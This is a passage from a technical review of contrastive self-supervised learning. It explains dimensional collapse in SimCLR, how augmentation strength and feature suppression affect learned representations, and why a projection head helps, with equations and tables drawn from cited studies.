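$$X=\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}(x_i-x_j)(x_i-x_j)^{\top}-\sum_i(1-\alpha_{ii})(x_i-x_i')(x_i-x_i')^{\top}$$

The first sum is a weighted covariance of the differences between images, and the second is a weighted covariance of the differences between two views of the same image. The weights grow in directions where the first sum is larger, because $X$ is positive there, and shrink in directions where the second is larger.

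If $X$ stays fixed, the weights along an eigenvector of $X$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ are multiplied by $e^{\lambda t}$ after time $t$. For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.5 in one direction and $-1$ in another, then by time 3 the weights along the first have grown by a factor of about 4.5, and those along the second have shrunk to about 0.05 of their starting size. If the two started equal, they now differ by a factor of about 90, and the variances of the outputs differ by a factor of about 8,000.

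Jing and colleagues tested this with a 16-by-16 weight matrix. The inputs were 10,000 random points with variance 1 in each of the 16 coordinates. Augmentation added noise to only eight of the coordinates. Weak noise left the spectrum of the weights broad. Strong noise, for example with a standard deviation of 1.5, produced very small singular values.

### The augmentation noise cancels

The condition "more augmentation variance than data variance" is complicated by the fact that negatives are augmented too, so the differences between images also contain noise. In a noisy coordinate of the simulation, the data have variance 1 and the noise has variance $1.5^2 = 2.25$. Two views of the same image differ only by noise, and their difference has variance $2 \times 2.25 = 4.5$. Views of two different images differ by both data and noise, and their difference has variance $2 \times (1 + 2.25) =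 6.5$. If all negatives have the same weight, the noise cancels and the net drive is proportional to $6.5 - 4.5 = 2$, which is twice the data variance and therefore positive however strong the noise is.

The drive can turn negative only because the loss weights negatives unequally. It emphasises negatives close to the anchor, which differ from it by less than 6.5. While $W$ is large along the noisy coordinate, the weighted figure can drop below 4.5, and $W$ then shrinks along that coordinate. As it shrinks, the coordinate has less influence on which negatives are close, so the weighted figure rises back towards 6.5. The drive becomes positive again, and $W$ stops shrinking before it reaches zero. This argument assumes that the coordinate varies independently of the others. The simulation compared embeddings by dot product instead of distance, but the drive near zero is positive there too.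 Holding $X$ fixed removes this feedback, so $W$ vanishes along the noisy coordinate instead of settling at a small value.

Ziyin and colleagues conclude from their analysis of the loss that competition between data and augmentation is not enough to cause dimensional collapse, and that this collapse does not occur in the setting Jing and colleagues studied. They prove that every local minimum of the loss in their linear model uses as many directions as possible. Tian, one of Jing's co-authors, agrees on the main point, noting in the lecture slides *Toward Better Understanding of Deep Contrastive Learning* (2022) that the one-layer collapse "will not happen" with large batches and equal weights.

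If the repulsion is weighted half as much as in InfoNCE, the original condition does hold, and a direction collapses exactly when its augmentation variance exceeds its data variance. The drive in the example becomes $3.25 - 4.5 = -1.25$, so the noisy coordinate collapses. Ziyin and colleagues used such a loss to collapse chosen directions. Their inputs had two features, only one of which mattered for a later prediction task. Noise on the irrelevant feature removed it and improved the predictions, while equal noise on both features made them worse, so losing a direction is harmful only if a later task needs it.

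In the same linear model, weight decay also eliminates every direction whose data variance is smaller than the decay strength, even without augmentation.

### Fixed length brings the competition back

SimCLR compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which ignores their length. The model above lets embeddings grow without limit, so they can grow along one direction without shrinking along another, which is impossible when their total length is fixed.

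Ziyin and colleagues approximate this by fixing the average squared length of the embeddings at 1. For each direction, let $s_k$ be the fraction of the variance that comes from differences between images rather than from augmentation. At any equilibrium with $m$ surviving directions, each of them must satisfy

$$s_k > \bar s - \frac{2}{m}$$

where $\bar s$ is the average of $s_k$ over the survivors. What counts is how a direction compares with the others.

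In the 16-coordinate example, the clean coordinates have $s = 1$ and the noisy ones have $s = 1/3.25 = 0.31$. If all 16 survived, the average would be 0.65 and the threshold would be 0.53, which is above the noisy coordinates' $s$. An equilibrium that keeps all eight clean coordinates cannot keep any noisy ones. With weaker noise, of standard deviation 0.5, the noisy coordinates have $s = 0.8$, which is above the threshold of 0.775, so all 16 can survive.

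These figures assume a temperature of 1. At SimCLR's temperature of 0.1, a direction's share of useful variance, $s$, can fall ten times further below the average, by up to $20/m$, before the direction is lost. With 16 directions this limit is 1.25, so none would be lost, since $s$ lies between 0 and 1. With 128 directions the limit is 0.16. The condition comes from an approximation of the loss for small weights, and a linear layer can fix only the average length of the embeddings, not the length of each one. The condition makes augmentation a plausible cause of the missing directions in SimCLR, but it can't be used to predict how many there should be.

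### Two layers and the growth of singular values

Jing and colleagues' other explanation applies when augmentation is weak and $X$ is positive in every direction. It needs at least two layers. Let $z = W_2W_1x$, with nothing between the layers. One matrix could do the same job, so the extra layer adds parameters without adding anything the network can express. It does change how training proceeds:

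$$\frac{dW_1}{dt}=W_2^{\top}W_2W_1X,\qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt}=W_2W_1XW_1^{\top}$$

If we multiply these out, $W_1W_1^{\top}$ and $W_2^{\top}W_2$ change at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant throughout training. As the weights grow, this difference becomes negligible relative to the two products, which are then nearly equal. The layers are then aligned, meaning that the second layer most strongly amplifies the directions in which the first layer's outputs are largest.

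Once the layers are aligned, each direction has one singular value in each layer, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. With $\lambda$ the value of $X$ along that direction,

$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt}=\lambda\,\sigma_2^2\,\sigma_1,\qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt}=\lambda\,\sigma_1^2\,\sigma_2$$

When the layers are balanced, so that $\sigma_1=\sigma_2=\sigma$, both equations become $d\sigma/dt=\lambda\sigma^3$. A direction that starts five times weaker therefore grows 125 times more slowly. With $\lambda$ fixed, the solution is

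$$\sigma(t)=\frac{\sigma(0)}{\sqrt{1-2\lambda\,\sigma(0)^2\,t}}$$

Take two directions that start at 0.5 and 0.1, both with $\lambda=1$:

| | Strong direction | Weak direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 |
| One layer, time 1.5 | 2.24 | 0.45 | 5 |
| Two layers, time 1.5 (each layer) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 9.9 |

With one layer, both directions grow by the same factor, so the ratio between them does not change. With two layers, the strong direction doubles while the weak one grows only from 0.100 to 0.102. An input passes through both layers, which multiplies the difference, and variance is the square of the result, so the ratio of output variances rises from 625 to about 9,400. On a logarithmic plot of the spectrum, the weak direction would look as if it had collapsed.

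But the weak direction has not shrunk. With a positive drive it can only grow, and if the drive stayed at 1, it would begin its own rapid rise shortly before time 50. The drive cannot really stay fixed, because the strong direction would then reach infinity at time 2. The weak direction may stay small because the drive fades. Once the strong directions separate the images well, $\alpha_{ii}$ is close to 1, every $\alpha_{ij}$ is close to 0, and both sums in $X$ are small. A direction that is still weak by then may have little drive left to make it grow, so it can stay weak for the rest of the run.

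This tendency of gradient descent to favour some solutions over others, even when no term in the loss rewards them, is called implicit regularisation. Researchers often credit it with helping networks generalise in supervised learning, but Meta AI describes it as a drawback in contrastive learning, where it can limit how much information the embeddings carry.

Jing and colleagues checked the two-layer theory with another 16-by-16 simulation, this time with almost no augmentation noise. The layers aligned, and the lowest singular values stayed far below the others. They had also started far below, since the initial values ranged from 1 down to about 0.005. Because the data varied equally in all directions, the theory predicts no gap when all singular values start equal. The simulation therefore shows that training keeps and widens an existing inequality. This is relevant to real networks because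 ordinary random weight matrices have unequal singular values. In further runs, adding layers collapsed more directions, and inserting a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, made little difference.

For a deeper linear network with $n$ balanced layers, the same calculation gives growth proportional to $\sigma^{2n-1}$, so a larger initial $\sigma$ is a greater advantage in deeper networks. In Tian's analysis, if the weights on the negatives never change, every layer of a deep linear network ends up with a single direction, the one along which the data vary most. SimCLR kept nearly 100 directions, so a model with fixed weights overstates the loss of dimensions. This is probably because real training shifts weight to whichever images are still too close together, and separating those can require new directions.

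### Directions that arrive late

Weak directions can lag even without a second layer. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, solved the training of a one-layer linear model exactly, using a slightly simplified version of the Barlow Twins loss. Their model learns its embedding one direction at a time. Each direction has a strength $\gamma_j$, which measures how much the two views vary together along it. If the weights along a direction start at a small size $s_j(0)$, they stay small until about the time

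$$\tau_j=\frac{-\log\left(s_j(0)^2\,\gamma_j\right)}{8\gamma_j}$$

and then rise quickly to their final size. With a starting size of 0.01, a direction of strength 1 appears at about time 1.2 and a direction of strength 0.1 at about time 14.4. The starting size is inside a logarithm and has little effect, so the order depends mostly on the data.

In this model, every direction with a positive strength eventually contributes equally to the embedding, provided there are enough coordinates to hold it. The model's loss explicitly enforces this, whereas SimCLR's does not, so the theory doesn't show that a direction SimCLR learns late will come to contribute as much as the earlier ones. But Simon and colleagues also trained ResNets with the Barlow Twins, VICReg and SimCLR losses and saw the stepwise pattern in all three, with embeddings that began with few directions and gained them one after another.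 The steps were clearest when the initial weights were small, and they still appeared in realistic configurations.

The SimCLR spectrum was measured after 100 passes, and training may not yet have reached some of the 30 missing directions. If so, the number of missing directions should fall across spectra taken at successive stages of one run. If augmentation or weight decay had removed them, longer training would not bring them back. A single spectrum cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

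### Evidence from nonlinear networks

Jing and colleagues simplify their equations by assuming that the layers are linear, augmentation is noise added to the input, $X$ stays fixed, and the embeddings have no fixed length. Cropping a photograph breaks the noise assumption because the change it makes depends on what is in the picture. In *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026) therefore object that the evidence about causes was limited to toy examples.

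To look for the effect of augmentation in trained networks, Ziyin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer with the SimCLR loss on CIFAR-10, using 128-dimensional outputs and normalisation. They then split the singular values of the last layer's weights into a larger and a smaller half, rescaled each half separately and computed the loss for every combination. As augmentation became stronger, the points of lowest loss moved as the linear theory predicts, including towards states in which directions are lost. The agreement is qualitative, and the ResNet also used a weight decay of $10^{-3}$, a thousand times SimCLR's default. In the theory, weight decay by itself promotes collapse.

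*Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Cosentino, Sengupta et al., 2022) also links the collapse of the projection head to the strength and number of augmentations. According to its analysis, the encoder can reduce this collapse by mapping the differences between views onto only a few directions, so that the head has fewer directions to discard.

To find where in a network embeddings lose dimensions, Manna and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with and without a projection head, and compared the spectra of successive layers. The spectrum was narrow mainly in the layer that fed the loss, which was the encoder's last layer when there was no head. The encoder's second-to-last layer had almost the same spectrum with or without a head.

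The two-layer theory predicts a more gradual change. In the example above, a ratio of 9,400 between the output variances comes with a ratio of about 97 after the first layer, because alignment spreads the inequality across both layers. If the same happened in a real encoder, moving the loss one layer closer should have noticeably narrowed the layer before it. ResNets differ from the theory in several ways that could prevent this, including their nonlinearities, batch normalisation and shortcuts that carry signals around layers.

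The same paper shows mathematically that if the input to a linear layer varies in every direction but its output does not, the layer's weights must be the cause. This is true almost by definition and does not explain why training produces such weights. Some channels in the last layer had weights close to zero, which is one way to lose a direction. A layer can also lose a direction when all its weights are large, if two of its outputs are identical.

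An intervention by Manna and colleagues gives firmer evidence that the last layer matters. They added a penalty that regularises only that layer's weights. The penalty raised SimCLR's accuracy by more than one percentage point on the ImageNet subset and did better than a similar penalty on every layer.

Nonlinearity may also reverse the effect of extra parameters, which make a linear network lose directions but can help a nonlinear one find them. Tian shows that every unit in a linear layer converges to the same dominant direction of the data, so adding units doesn't help. With a nonlinear activation, there can be several stable patterns, and units with different starting weights can converge to different ones. Tian tested this on artificial sequences built from a small set of symbols, measuring how well the learned weights matched the symbols that mattered. When there was only one relevant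 pattern at each position, the linear network did better, and extra units did not help it. When there were several patterns and more units than patterns, the ReLU network did better. These networks were small, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

The learning rate also matters, since very long steps can drive embeddings onto a line, as Li and colleagues found in their simulation. Ziyin and colleagues list such effects as a limitation of their analysis, which describes where the minima are. A large learning rate with a small batch can sometimes lead training to a saddle point instead, where the embeddings span fewer directions.

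### A variational version of SimCLR

One recent method flattens the spectrum by adding noise to the embeddings themselves. Jeong, Kim and Hero (2025), in *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning*, call it VSimCLR. For each view, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$ for every coordinate, instead of a single number. The program draws a random vector from this distribution, scales it to length 1 and applies InfoNCE to the result. It also adds a penalty that pulls each distribution towards a standard bell curve:

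$$\frac{1}{2d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left(\sigma_k^2+\mu_k^2-1-\log\sigma_k^2\right)$$

Here $d$ is the embedding dimension. Vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution are spread evenly over the sphere after being scaled to length 1.

With a ResNet-18 and 128-dimensional embeddings, VSimCLR had a much flatter spectrum than SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, it had nearly twice as many dominant directions as SimCLR.

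Jeong and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, but the noise is a more likely reason. The penalty alone does not force the encoder to use every coordinate, because a coordinate with $\mu_k=0$ and $\sigma_k^2=1$ for every image carries no information and incurs no penalty. When every coordinate is noisy, an encoder can convey more by spreading its signal than by concentrating it. For example, if the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate and the signal has a total variance of 4, the signal can carry at most about 1.2 bits in a single coordinate, but 2 bits when spread equally over four.

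On CIFAR-10, the variance of the noise was typically a little over 0.2 per coordinate. This noise alone would give random draws from the distributions a flatter spectrum than the means, so only the spectrum of the means can show that the encoder itself uses more directions.

Jeong and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the outputs, using the means for VSimCLR. The percentage of test images classified correctly was:

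| Dataset | SimCLR | VSimCLR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.42 | 81.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.56 | 54.58 |
| Caltech-256 | 43.14 | 48.50 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 38.95 | 37.70 |
| STL-10 | 60.44 | 60.11 |

Accuracy rose by three to five points on three datasets and fell slightly on the other two. Jeong and colleagues describe these small decreases as within experimental variance and think the penalty probably caused them. On the two datasets with published spectra, accuracy was higher and the spectrum was flatter. But VSimCLR changes both the noise and the loss, so the gain could come from either rather than from the additional directions.

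## How do the choice and strength of augmentations change the risk?

If augmentation is too weak, a contrastive model can match views using trivial features, such as a picture's overall colour. Augmentation that is too strong leaves the two views with so little in common that a constant output becomes the best solution. Between these extremes, stronger augmentation can remove directions from the embedding and still raise accuracy, as long as later tasks do not need the removed features. Most of the evidence on augmentation strength is about accuracy, which can change while the number of directions a model uses stays the same.

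### Stronger colour distortion in SimCLR

In the linear models of dimensional collapse, a direction is at risk when augmentation changes it much more than it changes the others. One might therefore expect strong augmentation to do harm. Chen and colleagues found the opposite when they varied the strength of SimCLR's colour distortion. At strength 1, contrast and saturation could change by up to 80%, and hue could shift by up to a fifth of the colour wheel. Lower strengths reduced these limits in proportion. The percentage of ImageNet test images classified correctly was:

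| Colour distortion | SimCLR (linear probe) | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 1/8 | 59.6 | 77.0 |
| Strength 1/4 | 61.0 | 76.7 |
| Strength 1/2 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| Strength 1 | 63.2 | 75.7 |
| Strength 1, with blur | 64.5 | 75.4 |
| AutoAugment | 61.1 | 77.1 |

AutoAugment is a set of augmentations that other researchers found by searching for what helps supervised training. It worked best for the supervised network, but for SimCLR it did worse than plain colour distortion.

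The supervised decline came partly from training for only 90 passes through the data. After 500 passes, accuracy was 76.7% with colour distortion and blur, against 76.2% with cropping alone. SimCLR still gained far more. A supervised network uses its labels to learn which differences between images matter, whereas SimCLR learns this mainly from augmentation.

These results don't contradict the theory, because they measure accuracy on $h$ and the theory is about the directions of $z$. If strong colour distortion removes a direction that encodes the tint of a photograph, the spectrum of $z$ becomes narrower, but a classifier that distinguishes dogs from boats loses little accuracy. The encoder may also keep in $h$ some of the information that the projection head discards.

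### Why cropping needs colour distortion

To find out which augmentations matter, Chen and colleagues tested them one at a time and in pairs. Cropping was hard to leave out because ImageNet pictures differ in size. They therefore cropped and resized every image first, left one copy as it was, and applied the transformations under test only to the other copy. This one-branch design lowers accuracy overall, so the figures are comparable with each other but not with SimCLR's usual results. A second crop alone gave 33.1%. The other transformations gave:

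| Transformation | Alone | Following a crop |
|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 18.8 | 56.3 |
| Sobel filter (keeps edges) | 4.0 | 46.0 |
| Random noise | 9.8 | 39.9 |
| Blur | 2.6 | 35.0 |
| Cutout (hides a patch) | 25.6 | 33.9 |
| Rotation | 2.6 | 30.2 |

No single transformation was enough to learn good representations, even though the models could identify the positive pairs almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues suggest that cropping alone fails because most crops of a photograph have similar colours. They plotted histograms of pixel intensity for several crops of two pictures, and the histograms alone distinguished the pictures. A network could therefore match crops by their histograms without recognising any object. Colour distortion makes the histograms of two crops from the same picture differ, so the network can no longer match them this way.

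This is a conjecture, but the table supports it. The two best partners for cropping, colour distortion and the Sobel filter, both disrupt the colour histogram. Blur, cutout and rotation leave it largely intact, and adding any one of them to cropping changed the result by less than three points.

### Identical views

If the augmentation does nothing, both views of an image are identical, and every encoder, even an untrained one, gives them the same embedding and a similarity of 1. Training can then lower the loss only by moving the embeddings of different images apart. Any feature that distinguishes the images works for this, so average brightness or a pattern of camera noise is as useful as the shape of a dog.

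Even when the two views of each input are identical, the contrastive loss favours embeddings spread in all directions over collapsed ones. A constant output has a loss of $\log(2N-1)$, which almost any encoder can beat. The danger is that the embeddings will be well spread but useless.

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025) prove in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* that a model can minimize the contrastive loss without learning features that separate the classes. They place each image at a random point on the sphere and give both its views that same point. With enough images, this arrangement reaches the lowest possible loss, but with $K$ equally common classes, a classifier using these embeddings can do hardly better than the guessing rate, $1/K$. The embeddings would have a flat spectrum, so a test for dimensional collapse would not detect the problem.

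Real networks do better than this because they tend to give similar outputs to similar pictures. When Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with crops covering at least 99% of each picture, a linear probe reached 25% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

### Views that share no information

At the other extreme, imagine cropping every image to a single pixel and replacing its colour at random. The views would contain no trace of the images they came from, and no encoder could then do better on average than a constant output. To prove this, let $p_k$ be the probability that the softmax in NT-Xent assigns to candidate $k$ as the partner of view $i$. If the true partner is view $j$, the loss is $-\log p_j$. Because the views carry no information about their images, all $2N$ of them are independent draws from one distribution. Swapping the positive with any negative leaves the probability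 of the batch unchanged, a property called exchangeability. The expected value of $-\log p_k$ is therefore the same for all $2N-1$ candidates, and we can replace the loss by an average over them:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p_j]=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{2N-1}\sum_{k\neq i}-\log p_k\right]\ \ge\ -\log\frac{1}{2N-1}=\log(2N-1)$$

The inequality holds because $-\log$ is a convex function and the probabilities add up to 1, so their average is $1/(2N-1)$. For example, a batch of two images gives each view three candidates. If each candidate is equally likely to be the positive, the average loss is 1.61 when the model assigns them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and 1.10 when it assigns 1/3 to each.

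A constant output reaches the bound because it makes all the probabilities equal. With cosine similarity, an output can reach the bound only if all its embeddings point in the same direction. This is because each view must be equally similar to all the others in almost every batch, and some batches contain two views with almost the same embedding. The similarity of those two is close to 1, so all the similarities must be 1. Under these conditions the constant output is a minimum of the expected loss, whereas with informative views it is a saddle. Embeddings in random directions have a higher loss, so training would favour collapse.

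The proof assumes the program draws new views each time. If it drew two views per image once and reused them, a network could memorise which views belong together.

Partial information gives a less extreme version of the same result. Mutual information measures how much one view reveals about the other, and Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, use a standard bound that relates it to the loss:

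$$L\ \ge\ \log K - I(v_1;v_2)$$

Here $K$ is the number of candidates, and the negatives are drawn independently. If two views share 2 nats of information (the unit for natural logarithms) and there are 8,191 candidates, the loss cannot fall below about 7.0, while a constant output gives 9.0. Stronger augmentation reduces the information the views share, so it reduces how much a model can gain by moving away from a constant output, well before that gain reaches zero.

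Cheng, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding InfoNCE*, work out what happens to individual pairs of views. For two possible views $a$ and $b$, let $c_1$ be the probability that one randomly chosen image produces both, and $c_2$ the probability that two independently chosen images produce them. With $n$ candidates, their idealised analysis predicts that training moves the softmax probability for the pair towards

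$$\frac{c_1}{c_1+(n-1)c_2}$$

If augmentation removes all information about the image, $c_1=c_2$ and the target is $1/n$, which is chance level. In a test on artificial data where each of three items could turn into any of the three, the formula gave 0.00122 for the first item paired with another copy of itself. The measured value was 0.00115, and chance level was about 0.001.

### Which features survive

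A feature helps to match views only if it stays recognisable in both and differs between images. Colour distortion makes colour unreliable, so an encoder does better by relying on shape and texture. Cropping makes an object's size and position unreliable. It also rewards an encoder for linking the parts of an object, because one view may show a dog's head and the other its body. SimCLR's default augmentations do not include large rotations, so the encoder can still use orientation.

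Losing a feature is harmful only if a later task needs it, so Tian and colleagues argue that the best views share exactly the information the task requires. If the views share less, the encoder misses something useful, and if they share more, it can fill up with irrelevant detail. This argument assumes that the encoder keeps only what the views share, which the contrastive loss does not guarantee.

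Their experiments used pairs of 64-by-64-pixel patches from the same high-resolution photograph and varied the distance between the patches from 64 to 384 pixels in each direction. As the distance increased, the estimated mutual information fell. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another small image collection, rose and then fell as expected, peaking at 128 pixels. *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (2020) also reports that views sharing too much or too little information give poorer representations. Both works compare information with accuracy, so they don't show whether the drop in accuracy with stronger augmentation came with a loss of dimensions.

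Augmentations stronger than SimCLR's defaults can improve accuracy on ImageNet. When Chen and colleagues added Sobel filtering, further colour changes and motion blur, accuracy after long training rose from 69.3% to 70.0%. Tian and colleagues reached 73.0% with a different set of strong augmentations, but their training method also differed from SimCLR's, so augmentation may not account for all the gain.

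### Feature suppression

When an easy feature is enough to keep the loss low, a model may fail to learn a harder one. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, call this feature suppression. By their definition, an encoder suppresses a feature if the distribution of its outputs is the same whatever value the feature takes, and distinguishes a feature if inputs with different values of it never share an output. If an encoder suppresses shape, for example, its outputs for circles have the same distribution as its outputs for squares, so no classifier could recover the shape from them.

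Robinson and colleagues prove that an encoder can minimize InfoNCE whether it captures a given feature or suppresses it. They assume unlimited negatives and images made of independent features, each spread evenly over a sphere like the one that holds the embeddings. An encoder that outputs only the first feature maps both views of an image to the same point and spreads different images evenly, so it achieves the lowest possible loss. An encoder that outputs only the second feature does equally well. Both encoders use every available direction in the embedding space, but each completely suppresses the feature that the other captures. Feature suppression is therefore a different failure from dimensional collapse, and checking the spectrum of the embeddings cannot rule it out.

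They also trained 33 SimCLR encoders on images with ten possible colours, shapes and textures, varying the settings of the loss. Encoders with a lower loss tended to predict colour better but shape and texture worse, so a falling loss does not show that a model is learning the features a later task needs.

Chen, Luo and Li, in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built datasets in which they could control the competing features. In one, they placed two handwritten digits on a canvas 112 pixels wide, with only random cropping and resizing as augmentation. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and they varied the size of the other. With a temperature of 0.2, a linear probe recognised the small digit as follows:

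| Size of the other digit | Accuracy on the small digit |
|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 98.7 |
| 40 pixels | 98.3 |
| 50 pixels | 87.5 |
| 60 pixels | 24.9 |
| 80 pixels | 20.3 |

An untrained network scored about 16.5%, so SimCLR had learned almost nothing about the small digit when the large digit was at its largest. It still recognised the large digit 99.4% of the time. A supervised network recognised both digits with at least 99% accuracy. Lowering the temperature to 0.05 delayed the decline, but accuracy on the small digit still fell to 39.9%.

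A second dataset gave each image extra channels containing a random number, which augmentation left unchanged. A few bits were enough to stop SimCLR from learning useful features of the pictures, because an encoder can greatly reduce the loss using only the number. Ten bits can represent 1,024 different numbers, so in a batch of 1,024 images each image shares its number with about one other on average. Using only the number can then reduce the loss from 7.6, the value for a constant output, to roughly 1. With 20 bits, shared numbers are rare and the loss can approach zero without any information from the picture. A larger batch makes shared numbers more common, but the batch must double with each extra bit to keep them equally common.

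The third, more realistic dataset consisted of ImageNet photographs overlaid with handwritten digits. As the number of different digit images increased, SimCLR became better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising the objects in the photographs. The increase hardly affected supervised training with the ImageNet labels.

In the second dataset, augmentation could have prevented the problem by randomising the extra channels separately in each view. This is much harder when the distracting feature resembles the useful one, as a large digit resembles a small one. In *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2023) similarly object that hand-designed augmentations do not work for all datasets and tasks.

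Augmentation can also cause suppression by disturbing a feature the model should learn. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) analyse a linear model with a related contrastive loss in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* In their setup, each image has a class feature, such as dog or cat, and a background. Augmentation slightly disturbs the class feature but leaves the background alone, and there are so many possible backgrounds that almost every image has its own. Among the solutions with the lowest loss, the one with the smallest weights ignores the class feature. This holds for any embedding size, although too few dimensions can also cause suppression.

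Xue and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent finds such solutions because it favours small weights, but do not prove that it does so here. Their result agrees with an earlier experiment on digits moving over colourful photographs. In that experiment, the background suppressed the digits, especially without colour distortion, and a larger embedding did not help. Strengthening an augmentation can therefore cause suppression or remove it, depending on whether the augmentation disturbs the useful feature or the distracting one.

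### Why views of different images should overlap

Contrastive learning usually places images of different cars near one another, even though it uses no class labels and pushes those images apart during training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overlap between views of different images. If a small crop of one car shows a tyre, and a crop of another car shows an almost identical tyre, the encoder must give both crops nearly the same embedding. Matching positive pairs also pulls each crop towards the other views of its own car, which brings the two cars together.

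They represent this as a graph in which each image is a point and a link joins two images that can produce the same view. The images of a class need not all be linked directly. It is enough that a chain of links connects any two of them, as long as no links lead to other classes. For a simple classifier that compares an image with the average embedding of each class, they prove that

$$L_{\text{class}}\ \le\ L_{\text{contrastive}}+2D\varepsilon+4\sqrt{\alpha}+\frac{e}{\sqrt{M}}$$

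- $D$ is the number of links needed to connect the images of a class.
- $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance between the embeddings of two positives.
- $\alpha$ is the probability that two positives belong to different classes.
- $M$ is the number of negatives.

Both losses are adjusted for their numbers of candidates and use a temperature of 1. Stronger augmentation adds links, which reduces $D$, but beyond some point it also makes classes indistinguishable, which increases $\alpha$. The theorem includes this trade-off but is too loose to predict accuracy. For example, if only 1% of positive pairs cross between classes, the third term is 0.4, while with ten classes the classification loss differs by only about 0.93 between a constant output and perfectly separated classes.

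A test of this idea on CIFAR-10 involved training with three ranges of crop size. Two images were linked if some of their views were very similar, as measured by an existing network.

| Area covered by each crop | Linear probe accuracy | Links |
|---|---|---|
| 99% to 100% | 25% | Almost none |
| 8% to 100% | 75% | 96.4% within a class |
| 1% to 3% | 29% | 87.6% between classes |

The smallest crops contain only about 10 to 30 of the picture's 1,024 pixels. With ten equally common classes, 90% of random pairs come from different classes, so the links carried almost no information about class at this augmentation strength. Accuracy was still well above the 10% expected from guessing, which rules out a completely constant representation but does not show how many directions the model used.

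The theory also helps explain how embeddings can lose dimensions while accuracy improves. If all the images of a class are connected and every positive pair matches perfectly, the whole class maps to a single point, as in neural collapse. The embeddings then vary in fewer directions than there are classes, yet a classifier for those classes does very well. If links also joined all the classes to each other, perfect matching would map every image to the same point, which is complete collapse. SimCLR doesn't match its positives perfectly because the negatives push linked images apart, so real embeddings should be less collapsed than in these cases.

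### Recent evidence, including medical and radio data

The augmentation strength that works best for ordinary photographs can be too high for other data. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Contrastive Learning for Retinal Imaging via Adjusted Augmentation Scales*, compared weak and strong augmentation on photographs of the retina. On the MESSIDOR-2 dataset, switching from strong to weak augmentation raised the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, from 0.838 to 0.848. The area under the precision–recall curve, which depends more on false alarms, rose from 0.523 to 0.597. They hypothesize that medical images resemble one another too closely for the usual positive and negative pairs to work well. Views of different patients' eyes may become indistinguishable at a strength that would still leave a dog distinguishable from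 a boat. The results are classification scores, so they support a lower strength for this kind of data but do not show that strong augmentation caused collapse.

Idris, Mohammed and Fanijo (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Stronger is not better* for medical image segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to a structure such as an organ. The usual combinations of strong augmentations did not always improve performance, and other augmentations worked better. This evidence also concerns task performance, not rank.

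The choice of augmentation can matter a lot for radio signals. *Self-supervised Radio Representation Learning* (2025) tested a frozen encoder on estimating the direction a signal comes from. Without augmentation, the mean absolute error was 30.43. Dropping the signal from some antennas during training reduced it to 8.94, and setting parts of the input to zero reduced it to 7.43. The experiment compared kinds of augmentation rather than strengths, and again measured error on the task.

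Cheng, Wang and Zhang varied the loss while keeping the augmentations fixed, and measured both accuracy and the spectrum. On CIFAR-10, a simplified contrastive loss without the softmax concentrated much of the variance in a few directions and reached 62.8% accuracy. InfoNCE had a smoother spectrum and reached 90.5%. Most newer versions of InfoNCE changed accuracy by less than a percentage point, and they conclude that changing the loss has limited effect when the augmentations stay fixed. A comparable test of augmentation would be to train one model at several augmentation strengths and record its accuracy and the spectra of $h$ and $z$ at each.

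## What does the projection head protect, and how?

The projection head protects information in the representation $h$ that the contrastive loss would otherwise push the encoder to discard. Without a head, the loss acts directly on $h$, which then varies along fewer directions and becomes much less useful to a linear probe. With a head, most of the damage happens in the head's output $z$, which users discard after training. Researchers largely agree on this but not on the mechanism, and none of the explanations covers every case.

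### Training with and without a head

Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 passes with a ResNet-50 and compared three designs. A linear probe on $h$ classified this percentage of images correctly:

| Head | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5 |
| One linear layer | 61.1 |
| Two layers with a nonlinearity | 66.5 |

Almost two thirds of the 15-point gain comes from a single linear layer. Such a layer adds little to what the network can compute, so most of the benefit must come from no longer applying the loss directly to $h$.

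Chen and colleagues found the same order in the original SimCLR experiments. The nonlinear head beat the linear one by about 3 points and no head by more than 10, almost regardless of the head's output size. When they probed both vectors of the same trained network, $h$ did better than $z$ by more than 10 points. The head's output $z$ is therefore about as poor as the output of an encoder trained without a head. *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (2024) notes that this is typical of deep networks, because in both cases the probe is applied to the layer on which the loss acts.

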